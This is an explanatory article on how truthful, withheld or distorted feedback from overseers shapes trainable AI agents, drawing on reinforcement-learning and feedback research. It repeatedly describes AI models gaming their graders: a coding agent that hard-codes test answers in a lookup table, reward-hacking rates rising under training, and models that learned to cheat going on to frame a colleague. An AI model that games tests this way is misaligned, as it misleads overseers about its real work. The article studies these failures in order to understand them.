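# Truthful, Withheld and Distorted Feedback to AI Agents That Can Still Be Trained

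## What an overseer's report is and how it reaches an agent in training

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that works through a task in many steps. It reads files, runs commands, writes code and uses the results to choose its next step. The overseer is the person, organisation or other program that judges this work. A report is anything the overseer passes on about the work, such as a score, a preference between two answers, a written criticism or a description of how the agent tends to behave.

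An overseer who notices a shortcoming (a way in which the agent's behaviour falls short of what the overseer wants) can report it accurately, keep quiet about it or misstate it. Economists have studied this choice in firms, where a manager often knows more about a worker's performance than the worker does. Many AI agents are trainable, meaning that their developers will go on changing their parameters (the numbers inside the model that determine how it responds). A trainable agent can read a report for information, as a worker would, but the report can also go straight into the procedure that changes the parameters, in which case the agent need not read it.

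### One fault and the possible reports of it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent for a function that converts dates from one format to another, and supplies six tests, each with an input date and the expected output. The agent writes a function that stores the six expected outputs and looks up the matching one. The function passes all six tests but fails on a seventh date. The overseer opens the file and sees that the function fails because it only looks up stored outputs.

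Agents do write code like this. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small parser to an operating-system kernel, with visible tests to work against and held-out tests that combined the same features. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores were lower, and the 90th-percentile gap widened by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. One agent's compiler was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, the usual term for behaviour that earns reward without doing the task. But the gap also includes programs whose parts do not fit together, and weaker models had larger gaps, as one would expect from lack of skill, so the size of the gap does not show how much of the failure was cheating.

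A truthful report matches what the overseer believes. In the dates example, it could be "the function looks up stored answers and converts nothing", or a mark of zero where zero means failure. A withheld report is a judgement the overseer has formed but does not pass on. A distorted report differs from the facts. It may be too favourable, such as "a sound general solution", or too harsh, such as "this agent fakes all its work".

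The test suite has also reported on the agent's work. It is a verifier, a program that marks answers right or wrong, and it has given a false positive by marking a wrong answer right. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), on test suites as the source of reward for coding agents, classes reward hacking as a special case of the false positive. Ordinary false positives come from gaps in the tests, while in reward hacking the agent actively exploits leaked information. So if the overseer keeps quiet, the agent still has the six passes as its verdict.

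A report can be both truthful and distorted. It is truthful if it matches what the overseer believes, and accurate if it matches the facts. An overseer who skims the file, sees six passes and sincerely reports a sound solution has made an honest error, so the report is truthful but inaccurate. An overseer who has read the lookup table and sends the same report is lying. A lie can also be accurate, as when an overseer mistakes good code for a lookup table but praises it to avoid conflict. Bias often falls between honest error and lying, since a lenient marker may not know that the marks are lenient. The report "your code passes all six tests" is accurate, but it withholds the judgement that matters, which is whether the solution is sound.

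### Four routes into the agent

The most direct route is a score that changes the parameters. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do; for a language model, that means the probability it gives to each possible answer to a prompt. Reinforcement learning, as Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, describe it, searches for the policy that gathers as much reward as possible, reward being a number that rates the agent's behaviour. With language models, the training program typically samples several answers to one prompt, a verifier or a person scores each, and the program shifts the parameters so that the better answers become more probable. The policy gradient gives the direction of the shift:

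$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\big[A(y)\,\nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $J$ is the average reward. The advantage $A(y)$ is the reward for $y$ minus a baseline, usually the average reward of the answers in the same group. The gradient $\nabla$ gives the direction of change in the parameters that raises a quantity fastest, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the policy's own answers. Training makes answers with rewards above the baseline more likely and those with rewards below it less likely.

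Suppose the coding agent makes eight attempts at the date function. Two use a lookup table and pass, while six try a real conversion and fail. The average reward is 0.25, so each lookup table has an advantage of +0.75 and each honest attempt −0.25, and the update makes lookup tables more common. If the overseer overrules the tests and gives the two lookup tables zero, all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the parameters don't change. The truthful score stops the update from reinforcing lookup tables, but it doesn't move the agent towards a correct conversion. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the general criticism that a pass or fail provides only one bit per attempt, with very little information about what went wrong or how to fix it.

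Preferences reach the parameters by a detour. The overseer looks at two attempts and picks the better one. A separate model, the reward model, learns to assign numbers to attempts so that its numbers predict the picks. In the formula that Zhang and colleagues give, the chance that a person prefers an attempt depends exponentially on its total reward. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward model's numbers in place of a score from the overseer. (Some methods skip the reward model and fit the policy to the comparisons directly.)

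Criticism can also go into the agent's prompt, such as "Your function handles only six dates. Write one that parses the input." This does not change the agent's parameters. The agent can use the criticism when it writes its next answer, but loses it when the conversation ends unless someone saves it where the agent will read it again. Reinforcement learning over the whole exchange does not necessarily fix this. Song and colleagues found that it improved the agent's second attempt, after the criticism, but did little for the first. They also point out that the training objective would make just as much sense if meaningless symbols replaced the criticism, so the policy might learn to ignore it.

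Their remedy is to turn the criticism into training text. In one version, the agent answers, reads a criticism and revises, and the training program then makes the revised answer more likely in response to the original prompt alone. Song and colleagues use the average score of the first attempts as the baseline for the revised answers. If the program compared the revised answers only with each other, and the criticism was so good that all of them were right, every advantage would be zero and the agent would learn nothing. In the other version, the agent learns to predict the criticism itself, word by word. For the date function, the first version would teach the agent to write the parser straight away, and the second would teach it to produce the overseer's complaint about lookup tables.

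Reports can also reach models more slowly, through training data. People describe AI systems in incident reports, evaluations and news articles, and developers may include that text in the training data of later models. A model trained on accounts of coding agents with lookup tables learns something about what coding agents do. Whether a true account might strengthen the fault this way is a separate question. Researchers imitate this process with synthetic document finetuning, in which they generate fictional articles that take some claim for granted and train a model on them as if they were ordinary text. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, used about 56,000 such documents to teach a model that reward hacking is acceptable because it helps developers find weak spots.

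### Evidence and cause

A criticism in a prompt and a reward in training can express the same judgement, yet they work in different ways.

An agent can weigh what it reads against other evidence, such as the code itself, and discount it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) formalizes this for a robot that learns from people. The robot starts with a probability for each guess about what the person wants, treats each piece of feedback as an observation, and updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. A parameter, β, represents how reliably the person's choices follow what they want. At β = 0, the feedback carries no information and the probabilities don't change. As β grows, the robot treats a choice as closer to proof of what the person wants.

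Language models may also discount what they read. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) wanted to change what a model believed about its grader, the process that scores its outputs. ("Belief" here need only mean a claim that the model's behaviour depends on.) They chose not to state the claim in the prompt, because the model would probably disbelieve it, or take it for a test and respond to the test. In one of their hand-picked transcripts, a model treats a stated grader preference as a trap. Economists who study "cheap talk" examine whether an agent has reason to believe a report it cannot check.

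A reward, by contrast, acts on the agent as a cause, whether or not the agent accepts it as deserved. The formula above contains the reward and the probability of the answer, but no term for that acceptance. If the overseer gives the lookup table full marks, lookup tables become more likely, even if the same model would call the code a fake when asked. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that the word "reward" misleads people into picturing something the agent wants or consults, when in fact "reward chisels cognitive grooves into an agent". Turner limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly and do not plan with a learned model of the world. The formula above belongs to that family.

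A reward can also change behaviour that it does not measure. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) describes an experiment on the model Qwen3-8B in which the reward depended only on whether the final answer was right. One training step still moved the model towards its "thinking" style of response, both when the step reinforced right answers and when it penalised wrong ones. The underlying difficulty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that a single final reward has to supervise many tokens, the word fragments that make up an answer. The reward does not distinguish the tokens that contributed to the result from those that did not.

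In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) used documents, worked examples and reinforcement learning to teach the open model gpt-oss-20b a set of rules, including never to game an evaluation. They then trained both the original and rule-trained models in coding environments that rewarded cheating. The original model's cheating rate on one set of coding tasks that can only be passed by cheating rose from 3% to 38%. The rule-trained models also learned to cheat on such tasks, and continuing to reward them for following the rules did not reduce this cheating. On short text tasks unlike the coding environments, however, the rule-trained models still cheated less than the original. A rule against cheating is not quite the same as disbelief in a grade, but it is about the closest thing to a prior objection that anyone can train into a model, and it did not stop reward from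 teaching these models to cheat.

In lecture slides, de Font Reaulx proposes a different model, in which reward signals are observations of an underlying value, so that inference can revise the value directly (someone wants a donut, reads "600 calories" and wants it less). Such an agent could discount a reward as it discounts a remark. Whether a report acts as evidence or as a cause therefore depends on the training method, and a single report can do both. The overseer's preference between two attempts is evidence for the reward model, whose fitting procedure can allow for unreliable judges. The reward model then produces a number that acts on the policy as a cause. Any discounting happens before that number reaches the agent, and the developer decides how much. Training text is also a mixed case, because it changes the parameters whether or not the agent would have believed it, but much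 of what it changes is what the agent believes.

### An agent that infers its grading rule

The distinction looks less clear for an agent that reads its prompt, works out how the grader will score it, and is then trained on the result. Suppose the coding agent infers from the prompt that only the six tests count, and writes the lookup table for that reason. Its belief about the grader then helps cause the reward that training uses to update it.

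An agent's beliefs about its grader affect its training because the policy gradient averages over the agent's own answers. Training can reinforce only what the agent tries, and what it tries depends on what it expects the grader to reward. Højmark and colleagues measured this dependence in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a capabilities training run without safety training. They gave two copies of each version opposite sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, the preferences are reversed. In a coding task that forced a choice between keeping a promise and finishing, a late version broke the promise 87% of the time with documents describing a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% with documents describing one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The rewards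 therefore appear to have made the model more responsive to evidence about rewards. Turner had described how this could happen. If an agent acts on thoughts about reward and then receives reward, the update strengthens those thoughts. Turner did not expect such thoughts to become an agent's main motive, and the experiment does not settle whether they do, because its definition of reward-seeking also covers a model that pleases the grader for the sake of some other goal.

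An agent that foresees the update might also protect itself by never producing the behaviour that the reward would reinforce. This changes which answers there are to reward, but the agent's disbelief still doesn't change the effect of a reward once it is given.

A report can also affect training more subtly, through the prompt, because the update changes the probability of an answer given a prompt. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model to imitate solutions that hard-code the expected test result, a small version of our lookup table. When they kept the training answers the same but added an instruction to the prompts asking for code that works only on the given test, the model afterwards hard-coded less under ordinary prompts and solved more problems correctly. Unrelated instructions worked much worse. The model learned by imitation, without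 any reward.

Jose and Stastny ran the comparison using reinforcement learning on coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Models that learned to cheat also misbehaved more in unrelated settings, for example by framing a colleague. A training prompt that described cheating as acceptable kept this wider misbehaviour near the level of models that had never cheated. Jose and Stastny note that another team saw no benefit on its models, and *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour until particular contexts trigger it. The 56,000 documents with much the same message did not help. The model endorsed the message in questioning and debate, but after training its misalignment scores were 0.37 to 0.55 per run, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had neither the documents nor the prompt. With or without the documents, the models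 that learned to cheat did so in nearly every attempt by the end of training.

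## What accurate reports add to later performance

A written criticism of the lookup table can explain how to convert a date, which a score of zero does not: "Lines 4 to 9 only store the six test answers. Split the input into day, month and year, then put them back in the new order." The agent can use that immediately to revise the function. An experiment that measures only the revision cannot show whether the agent will write a working converter next month, for another user and without any criticism in the prompt.

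### How much the detail helps a revision

In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) measured how much a user's comment helps a model repair a faulty answer. They took OpenAI's o3 model's answers to 500 difficult user questions on subjects such as software, mathematics and logic. Another model then planted four kinds of error in these answers, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One planted error removed the condition from a database command for deleting inactive accounts, so that the command deleted every account.

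A model then revised each answer after receiving either no comment or a short remark like one a hurried user might type. The remarks had three levels of detail, and a judge model checked whether the revision had fixed the planted error.

| Comment available to the reviser | Gemini 3 Flash (larger) | Qwen3-8B (smaller) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
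| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

For both models, the bare verdict produced roughly a third of the full gain, and what the comment said about the fault produced the rest. The two vaguer comments were tested on a smaller sample, 400 answers each. In one breakdown, the bare verdict lowered the larger model's repair rate from 84.8% to 79.6% where the planted error reversed a cause and its effect. A model told only that something is wrong may change a part that was right. The larger model may have scored high without any comment partly because it had planted the errors itself.

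Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 comments from real conversations, leaving out those that expressed only a personal preference, such as a follow-up request to make a pasta recipe vegan. With the comment, the share of resolved complaints rose from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one. These figures are less reliable than the ones for planted errors, because the judge agreed well with a human annotator on planted errors (a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect) but poorly on real comments (0.24). The comparison also favours the comment, because the reviser without it had to resolve a complaint it had never seen.

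The experiment involved no training, so the next user to ask the same question would be as likely as the first to get the faulty answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues found an obstacle to training on such revisions. A developer would need to pick out the good ones, often with a judge model that compares two answers. When the larger model had fixed a planted error only with the help of the comment, a stronger model from the same family chose the repaired answer over the unrepaired one just 54.6% of the time. It tended to favour polish over corrected content. It chose the repaired answer about 81% of the time for the smaller model's revisions, where the errors were easier for it to see. An accurate comment helps most when the model could not have found the fault alone, but that is also when a judge with similar abilities is least able to tell that the comment worked.

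Second attempts can also succeed for reasons other than feedback, such as a luckier answer, a corrected formatting slip or more computation. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) therefore compares feedback with unguided retries. Feedback that models wrote for themselves helped little more than retrying, while feedback from the strongest outside critics helped substantially more. The gains depended more on how well the revising model could use feedback than on which critic wrote it.

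### Correct criticism that does not get used

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested that ability under nearly ideal conditions. A solver model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini wrote a criticism of the error. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution. A filter masked the final answer wherever the criticism revealed it. The solver then tried again, up to ten times, with all its earlier attempts and their criticisms in the prompt. The five solvers were three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended reasoning, and the nine tasks ranged from trivia to competition mathematics.

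Jiang and colleagues compared each solver's accuracy with the attainable accuracy, which is what an ideal solver would score by making full use of the criticism. Every solver levelled off below it, usually after improving quickly for two to four rounds. On problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, even the best solvers ended 15–25% short. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the shortfall was 3–8%. No solver scored above 20% on an artificial task that applied the rules of base-16 arithmetic to ordinary-looking numbers, but the attainable accuracy was also lower there because the critic made mistakes.

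More detailed feedback still helped. With full criticism, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong, or eight more of the 30 problems. On GPQA it reached 96.5%, a gain of 10.6 points over the same baseline.

To find out why errors remained, Jiang and colleagues had another model sort the problems that Claude never solved, and human annotators agreed with 96% of a sample of its labels. On the four tasks they sorted, 63% to 100% of the remaining failures came from what they call feedback resistance, meaning that the solver did not apply clear and correct criticism. Despite its name, this category would also include a solver that accepts the criticism but lacks the skill to carry it out.

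Repeated answers explain part of why the solvers stayed below the attainable accuracy, but the rest of the cause is unknown. When the researchers drew 25 answers in each round and discarded those the solver had already tried, accuracy rose but still fell short of the attainable level. Solvers that had been more confident in their first answer, measured by the probability they gave to its words, were no worse at correcting it. Answers to questions about famous subjects, judged by Wikipedia page views, were no harder to correct than answers about obscure ones. The number of reasoning steps made little difference. Different models got stuck on different questions, so the cause was not a shared set of impossible problems. Most of these findings are missing correlations, which weaken an explanation without ruling it out, and the solvers date from 2024 and early 2025.

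### An early experiment with users' reactions

Jiang and colleagues did not change the solvers' parameters, and they named further training as the most promising remedy. An experiment from the year before had already used feedback from conversations to change a model's parameters, though its reports were much cruder than written criticism.

In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (Chen, Gul and colleagues, 2024), people played a game with a model. The person described some of ten abstract shapes, and the model had to select exactly those. After each round of about 330 games, an unchanged copy of the original model, rather than a person, judged the moves. It read what the person had typed after each move ("good", or "try again") and decided whether the reaction was positive. The training program then made the moves with positive reactions more likely. Over six rounds, the share of successful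 games rose from 31% to 82%.

To check whether the players had simply become better at describing shapes, Chen and colleagues brought back the first version of the model in the final round. That version succeeded in 33% of games, so the improvement came from changes to the later model's parameters. The improvement was confined to this one game, and they expect that the model's other abilities suffered.

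Training on negative reactions as well as positive ones gave worse results. The comparison is imperfect because those versions also used other training algorithms, but Chen and colleagues give a plausible explanation. The model had many possible moves, and a negative reaction discourages one without indicating a better one. The players' words often did indicate a better one ("deselect the last one"), but the method reduced each reaction to a number and discarded the words. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, arranges training methods by how much of a criticism they keep, from the full text to a single number. Most recent work on accurate reports tries to keep more of the text in order to learn more from failures.

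### Training the first attempt

Song and colleagues, whose two methods for putting criticism into the parameters were mentioned earlier, offer the most direct test of whether this works. In their experiments, a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answers a question. A much larger one, Qwen3-235B, then writes a criticism of under 200 words that identifies mistakes, offers hints and ends with a verdict. If the answer was wrong, the small model writes a new solution using the question, its first answer and the criticism. It is told not to mention the criticism, so the new solution could pass for a first attempt.

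In the first method, self-distillation, the update follows

$$g = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x')}\big[(R(y') - b)\,\nabla \log \pi(y' \mid x)\big]$$

where $x$ is the original prompt, $x'$ is the prompt with the first answer and the criticism added, $y'$ is the revised answer, $R(y')$ is its reward and $b$ is the average reward of the first attempts. This is the policy gradient, except that the model writes the answer in response to $x'$ and the update makes it more likely in response to $x$.

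If eight attempts at the date function all earn zero, the scores alone produce no update. If a criticism then leads to a revised function that parses dates correctly and earns a reward of 1, the revision's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1, and the update makes the agent more likely to write that function when given the request without the criticism.

Strictly, a program that learns from answers written under one prompt to improve its answers under another should weight each answer by $\pi(y' \mid x)/\pi(y' \mid x')$ to correct for the difference. For a long answer, this ratio is a product of one factor per token, and it varies so much that training becomes unstable. Song and colleagues left out the weights, which introduced some bias into the update but gave better results.

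The second method adds prediction of the criticism to ordinary reinforcement learning. It is less obvious why this should help, since a model could predict a complaint without learning to avoid the fault. Song and colleagues argue that a model learns very little from reward alone when success is rare. If a share $\varepsilon$ of attempts succeeds, training needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon$ attempts to estimate reliably even one component of the direction in which to move the parameters. The untrained model solved 0.1% of one type of puzzle, so training on it would need about a thousand attempts. A criticism of a failed attempt gives the model a target for every word it predicts, and learning to predict the criticism changes internal representations that the model also uses to answer. The mathematical result behind this argument covers an idealised early stage of training and proves that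 the representations change, but not that the answers get better.

Answers improved in the experiments. The scores below are for first attempts after training, with no criticism available. "Score only" is standard reinforcement learning on single answers. "Criticism in conversation" applies the same algorithm to the whole exchange, without either of the special methods.

| Task | Untrained | Score only | Criticism in conversation | Self-distillation | Predicting the criticism |
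| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzle) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix (puzzle) | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path (route through a grid) | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| LitBench (stories, marked 1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |

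Both methods beat training on scores alone, by 40 points or more on each of the three puzzles and by two to four on MATH500. The test puzzles were the same kind as the training puzzles, but the mathematics test differed from the training problems. Criticism in the conversation usually does little for the first attempt, but on Binary Matrix it produced nearly all of the gain.

A criticism can help where a score cannot, as it did on Shortest Path. When given only scores, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" for every grid. In one exchange, the critic pointed out that a particular downward move was open, and the model then found the route.

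These gains might have come entirely from the second attempt. Song and colleagues checked this on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics by replacing each criticism with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct. Self-distillation did clearly worse, although the model still had its second attempt. The experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from the criticism itself and how much from the critic's greater ability. The critic had about thirty times as many parameters as the learner, and no baseline trained the learner on the critic's own solutions.

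The two methods also differ in how much they depend on an accurate critic, because they train on different things. If mistaken criticism leads to a wrong revision, an accurate reward will be low, so self-distillation will not reinforce that revision. A model trained to predict the criticism learns to predict the mistaken criticism too. Song and colleagues recognise that feedback outside the laboratory may be noisy and expect developers would have to filter it.

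### Using several failures together

A criticism usually concerns one attempt, but reinforcement learning produces a group of attempts at each question, and they often fail in different ways. In *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put all the failed attempts and their criticisms into one prompt and asked the model for improved answers. If the original group contained no success, the training program replaced one of the failures with a successful revision, so that there was a success to reinforce.

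With the model Qwen3-8B, training on scores alone gave 55.1% on AIME 2024, an earlier method that used only criticisms gave 55.5%, and the combined method gave 58.5%. On AIME 2025, the figures were 38.0%, 37.9% and 41.7%. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, the earlier method beat training on scores alone by three points on AIME 2024, but for the larger model criticism alone added almost nothing in mathematics. This is a reason for caution about the large gains in Song's puzzles, especially since the critic in the mathematics experiments had the correct answers.

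Huang and colleagues also removed one source at a time. On conversational and writing tasks, performance fell by 18.9% without the criticisms and by 12.2% without the other attempts. In mathematics, it fell more without the other attempts (6.6%) than without the criticisms (4.9%). A set of failed attempts evidently contains some of the information that a critic would otherwise have to supply.

On conversational tasks, the combined method matched the final score of ordinary reinforcement learning in less than half the training steps, making it about 2.2 times as efficient per step. However, each step involves more work, because the model must write the revisions and a judge must mark them.

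The same training also made the model better at taking correction, which is relevant to the friction that Jiang and colleagues found. Huang and colleagues rewarded good revisions as well as good first answers. They then gave Llama-3.1-8B a checklist of what its answer should contain and counted a revision as successful only if it met every item. The untrained model succeeded in 31.8% of cases, the model trained on scores in 42.8%, and the model trained on both tasks in 57.1%. On legal questions, training on scores made the model slightly worse at using the checklist than the untrained model. Practice can therefore improve a model's ability to use an accurate report, and training that ignores this ability can weaken it. *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (2026) also combines an objective for answering without feedback with one for answering with it.

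### Gains that remain without the criticism

To test whether a gain lasts, researchers can take the feedback away. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) trains an agent on explanations of its own past attempts, then withholds those explanations in later attempts, so any benefit has to come through the parameters. The revisions that Don-Yehiya and Jiang studied would fail this test because nothing in the model had changed.

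Storing improved text instead of changing the parameters preserves only some of the gains. One of Song and colleagues' baselines worked this way. It raised the story-writing score from 4.20 to 8.25, a better result than reinforcement learning on scores, but left accuracy on Knights and Knaves at 5.5%, no better than the untrained model's. This may be because advice about style is easier to put in a prompt than skill at deduction.

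The gains that lasted came from training that used the feedback to change how the model acts without it. Song and Huang did this with revised answers, and Chen did it with only the tone of users' replies. A lasting gain therefore doesn't strictly require a detailed report. A detailed report matters most where the agent almost never succeeds, because a truthful score is nearly always zero there.

It is less certain how long such gains last. All three teams tested their models at or near the end of the training that used the feedback, on tasks that mostly resembled the training tasks. Later training for something else could undo the improvement, and these experiments do not show how quickly that would happen.

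## Withheld reports and what silence teaches

The overseer who opened the file and found the lookup table might tell nobody. The training program must still either leave that attempt out or give it a score, and the right choice depends on why the overseer kept quiet.

### Why a report is missing

Suppose an agent works through 100 episodes (complete attempts at a task) and succeeds in 60. The overseer judges all 100 but reports its judgments on only 70.

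The overseer might pick the 70 by lot to save time. The missing reports are then missing at random, because the gap has nothing to do with the result, and on average they cover 18 successes and 12 failures. An overseer who dislikes giving bad news omits reports selectively, and in the extreme case all 30 missing reports concern failures. An overseer can also keep reports out of training on purpose, so as to go on measuring the agent with them. (Managers sometimes delay a report to keep a worker trying, which is a question of incentives.)

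A developer who receives reports on 70 of 100 episodes can ignore the other 30, count them as successes or count them as failures. The table gives the success rate under each choice. The true rate is 60% in both rows.

| The 30 silent episodes | Ignored | Counted as successes | Counted as failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random (18 successes, 12 failures) | 42/70 = 60% | 72/100 = 72% | 42/100 = 42% |
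| Failures only | 60/70 = 86% | 90/100 = 90% | 60/100 = 60% |

If reports are missing at random, ignoring silence is right and only makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If the overseer withholds only failures, counting silence as failure gives the agent's true success rate, while ignoring silence or counting it as success overstates that rate.

The choice also changes the training update. Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure 0, with the average reward as the baseline. If all 100 reports arrive, 60 of them successes and 40 failures, each success has an advantage of +0.4 and each failure −0.6. If the overseer hides 30 failures and the program ignores them, the average rises to 0.86, so each success has an advantage of only +0.14 and each of the ten reported failures has −0.86. The update still favours success, but the combined advantage of the successes falls from 24 to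 about 8.6. The hidden failures contribute nothing to the update, which matters little if they resemble the reported ones. But if the overseer reports crashes and hides lookup tables, the update doesn't directly penalise lookup tables, and their probability falls only as that of successful answers rises.

If the program counts silence as approval, the average reward is 0.9, and the 30 hidden failures get the same advantage as the 60 real successes, +0.1. The update therefore reinforces a lookup table as much as a working converter. Once the agent has stopped crashing, every episode earns 1, all the advantages are zero, and training no longer changes the agent, which still writes lookup tables. A developer can end up treating silence as approval without deciding to, because a test suite supplies the reward and the overseer says nothing.

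### What people mean by giving no feedback

When a person could give feedback but doesn't, that choice is informative. Jeon and colleagues describe a robot that treats feedback as evidence of what a person wants. They model every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, which can include doing nothing. If someone watching the robot presses its off switch, that shows they prefer stopping to whatever the robot was about to do. Leaving the switch alone is therefore evidence that they prefer the robot's plan. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the robot has to guess the set of options, it may guess wrong. For example, it would be a mistake for the robot to treat silence as approval when the person has left the room.

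For a dog, silence often means the opposite. Many dog trainers give treats for the right behaviour and rarely punish, so a missing treat signals a mistake. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, put such habits into a formula:

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{right}) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_+ + \varepsilon\,\mu_-$$

$$P(\text{silence} \mid \text{wrong}) = \varepsilon\,\mu_+ + (1-\varepsilon)\,\mu_-$$

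Here $\mu_+$ is the chance that the trainer stays silent about an action that seems right, $\mu_-$ is the chance of silence about an action that seems wrong, and $\varepsilon$ is the chance that the trainer misjudges the action. For a trainer who mostly rewards, Loftin and colleagues suggest $\mu_+ = 0.1$ and $\mu_- = 0.9$, and they estimated $\varepsilon$ at 0.085 for their volunteers. With these numbers, silence follows 17% of right actions and 83% of wrong ones, so it is about five times as likely after a mistake. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are equal, silence gives no information about whether the action was right. For the overseer who hid 30 of 40 failures, $\mu_+ = 0$, $\mu_- = 0.75$ and $\varepsilon = 0$, so silence occurs only after a failure.

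To see how people give feedback, Loftin and colleagues asked volunteers to teach a cartoon dog to run towards whichever side of the screen a rat came from, by rewarding it, punishing it or doing nothing. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the volunteers usually responded to right actions and usually let wrong ones pass in silence. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both. They did the reverse, punishing mistakes and letting right actions pass, in only 6 sessions, and they rarely responded at all in 3. But the researchers had recruited some of the volunteers from dog-training groups. Paid workers on the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk usually responded to both in about 86% of sessions, and rewarded right actions but let mistakes pass in only 11%.

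A learning program therefore can't assume that silence always means the same thing. I-SABL, a program by Loftin and colleagues, estimates the trainer's habit during the session. It uses situations where explicit feedback has already settled which action is right to estimate how often the trainer stays silent after right and wrong actions, then applies that pattern to the situations that are still open. The researchers compared it with SABL, a similar program that ignores silence. The two took about equally long to learn half or three-quarters of the task, but I-SABL learned the whole task in significantly fewer steps. A late advantage is to be expected, since I-SABL needs some explicit feedback before it can interpret silence. The sample was small and favourable, though. Only 26 people finished training at least one virtual dog, and nearly all the participants had trained real dogs.

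SABL had a larger gain in another of their experiments, where it learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged rewards and punishments as numbers. SABL ignored silence there too, so its advantage came from treating feedback as evidence about which action is right. One of the averaging programs counted silence as a reward of zero, which lowers the average for a good action whenever the trainer stops praising it. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites earlier research which found that people do stop rewarding an agent once it seems to have learned the task. A program that counts silence as zero could then lose what it had learned.

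Cederborg and colleagues got their best results by counting silence as approval. They showed 26 people recordings of the game Pac-Man and asked them to mark moves as correct or bad. The participants left about 30% of the moves unmarked. A program then learned to play the game, using the marks to help choose its moves, and it did better when it treated silence as "good". In a later round, the researchers told half the participants that silence would count as "no mistake" and the other half that it would count as "could have done better". The program did better by treating silence as good even with marks from the second group.

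People may stay quiet when they are satisfied, whatever their instructions. A control test suggests another explanation. Marking every recorded move "good" gave better results than marking every move "bad", because the recorded player chose much better than at random. A beginner would therefore improve by copying those moves, whatever the silence meant, and Cederborg and colleagues accept that this explains part of their result.

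What silence means depends on how often the agent is right as well as on the trainer's habit. Suppose a trainer is five times as likely to stay silent after a mistake as after a correct action. If the agent is right half the time, silence means an 83% chance of a mistake. If it is right 95% of the time, silence raises the chance of a mistake from 5% to 21%, so most actions met with silence are still correct. A rule for interpreting silence that works early in training can therefore mislead the agent later, even if the trainer's habit stays the same.

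### Silence as the worst news

An overseer may also withhold a report to influence what the agent believes. Suppose the overseer holds a score for the agent between 0 and 100 and wants the agent to think it is as high as possible. The agent can verify any score it is shown, so the overseer can hide the score but not fake it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that hiding the score does not help in this situation.

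Suppose all scores from 0 to 100 are equally likely and overseers never show them. An agent that hears nothing can only guess the average, 50, so any overseer with a score above 50 would do better to show it. Once those overseers do, the hidden scores lie between 0 and 50 and average 25, so overseers with scores above 25 now gain by showing theirs. The average falls to 12.5, then to 6.25, and the process ends only when silence means a score of 0. The argument also holds when scores are not equally likely, because in any group of silent overseers with different scores, the highest score is above the group's average, and the overseer who holds it gains by showing it.

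When the only possible results are success and failure, the argument takes a single step. An overseer always gains by showing a success, so an agent that hears nothing can conclude that it failed. The argument does not work for reports that nobody can check, because an overseer with bad news could then claim good news.

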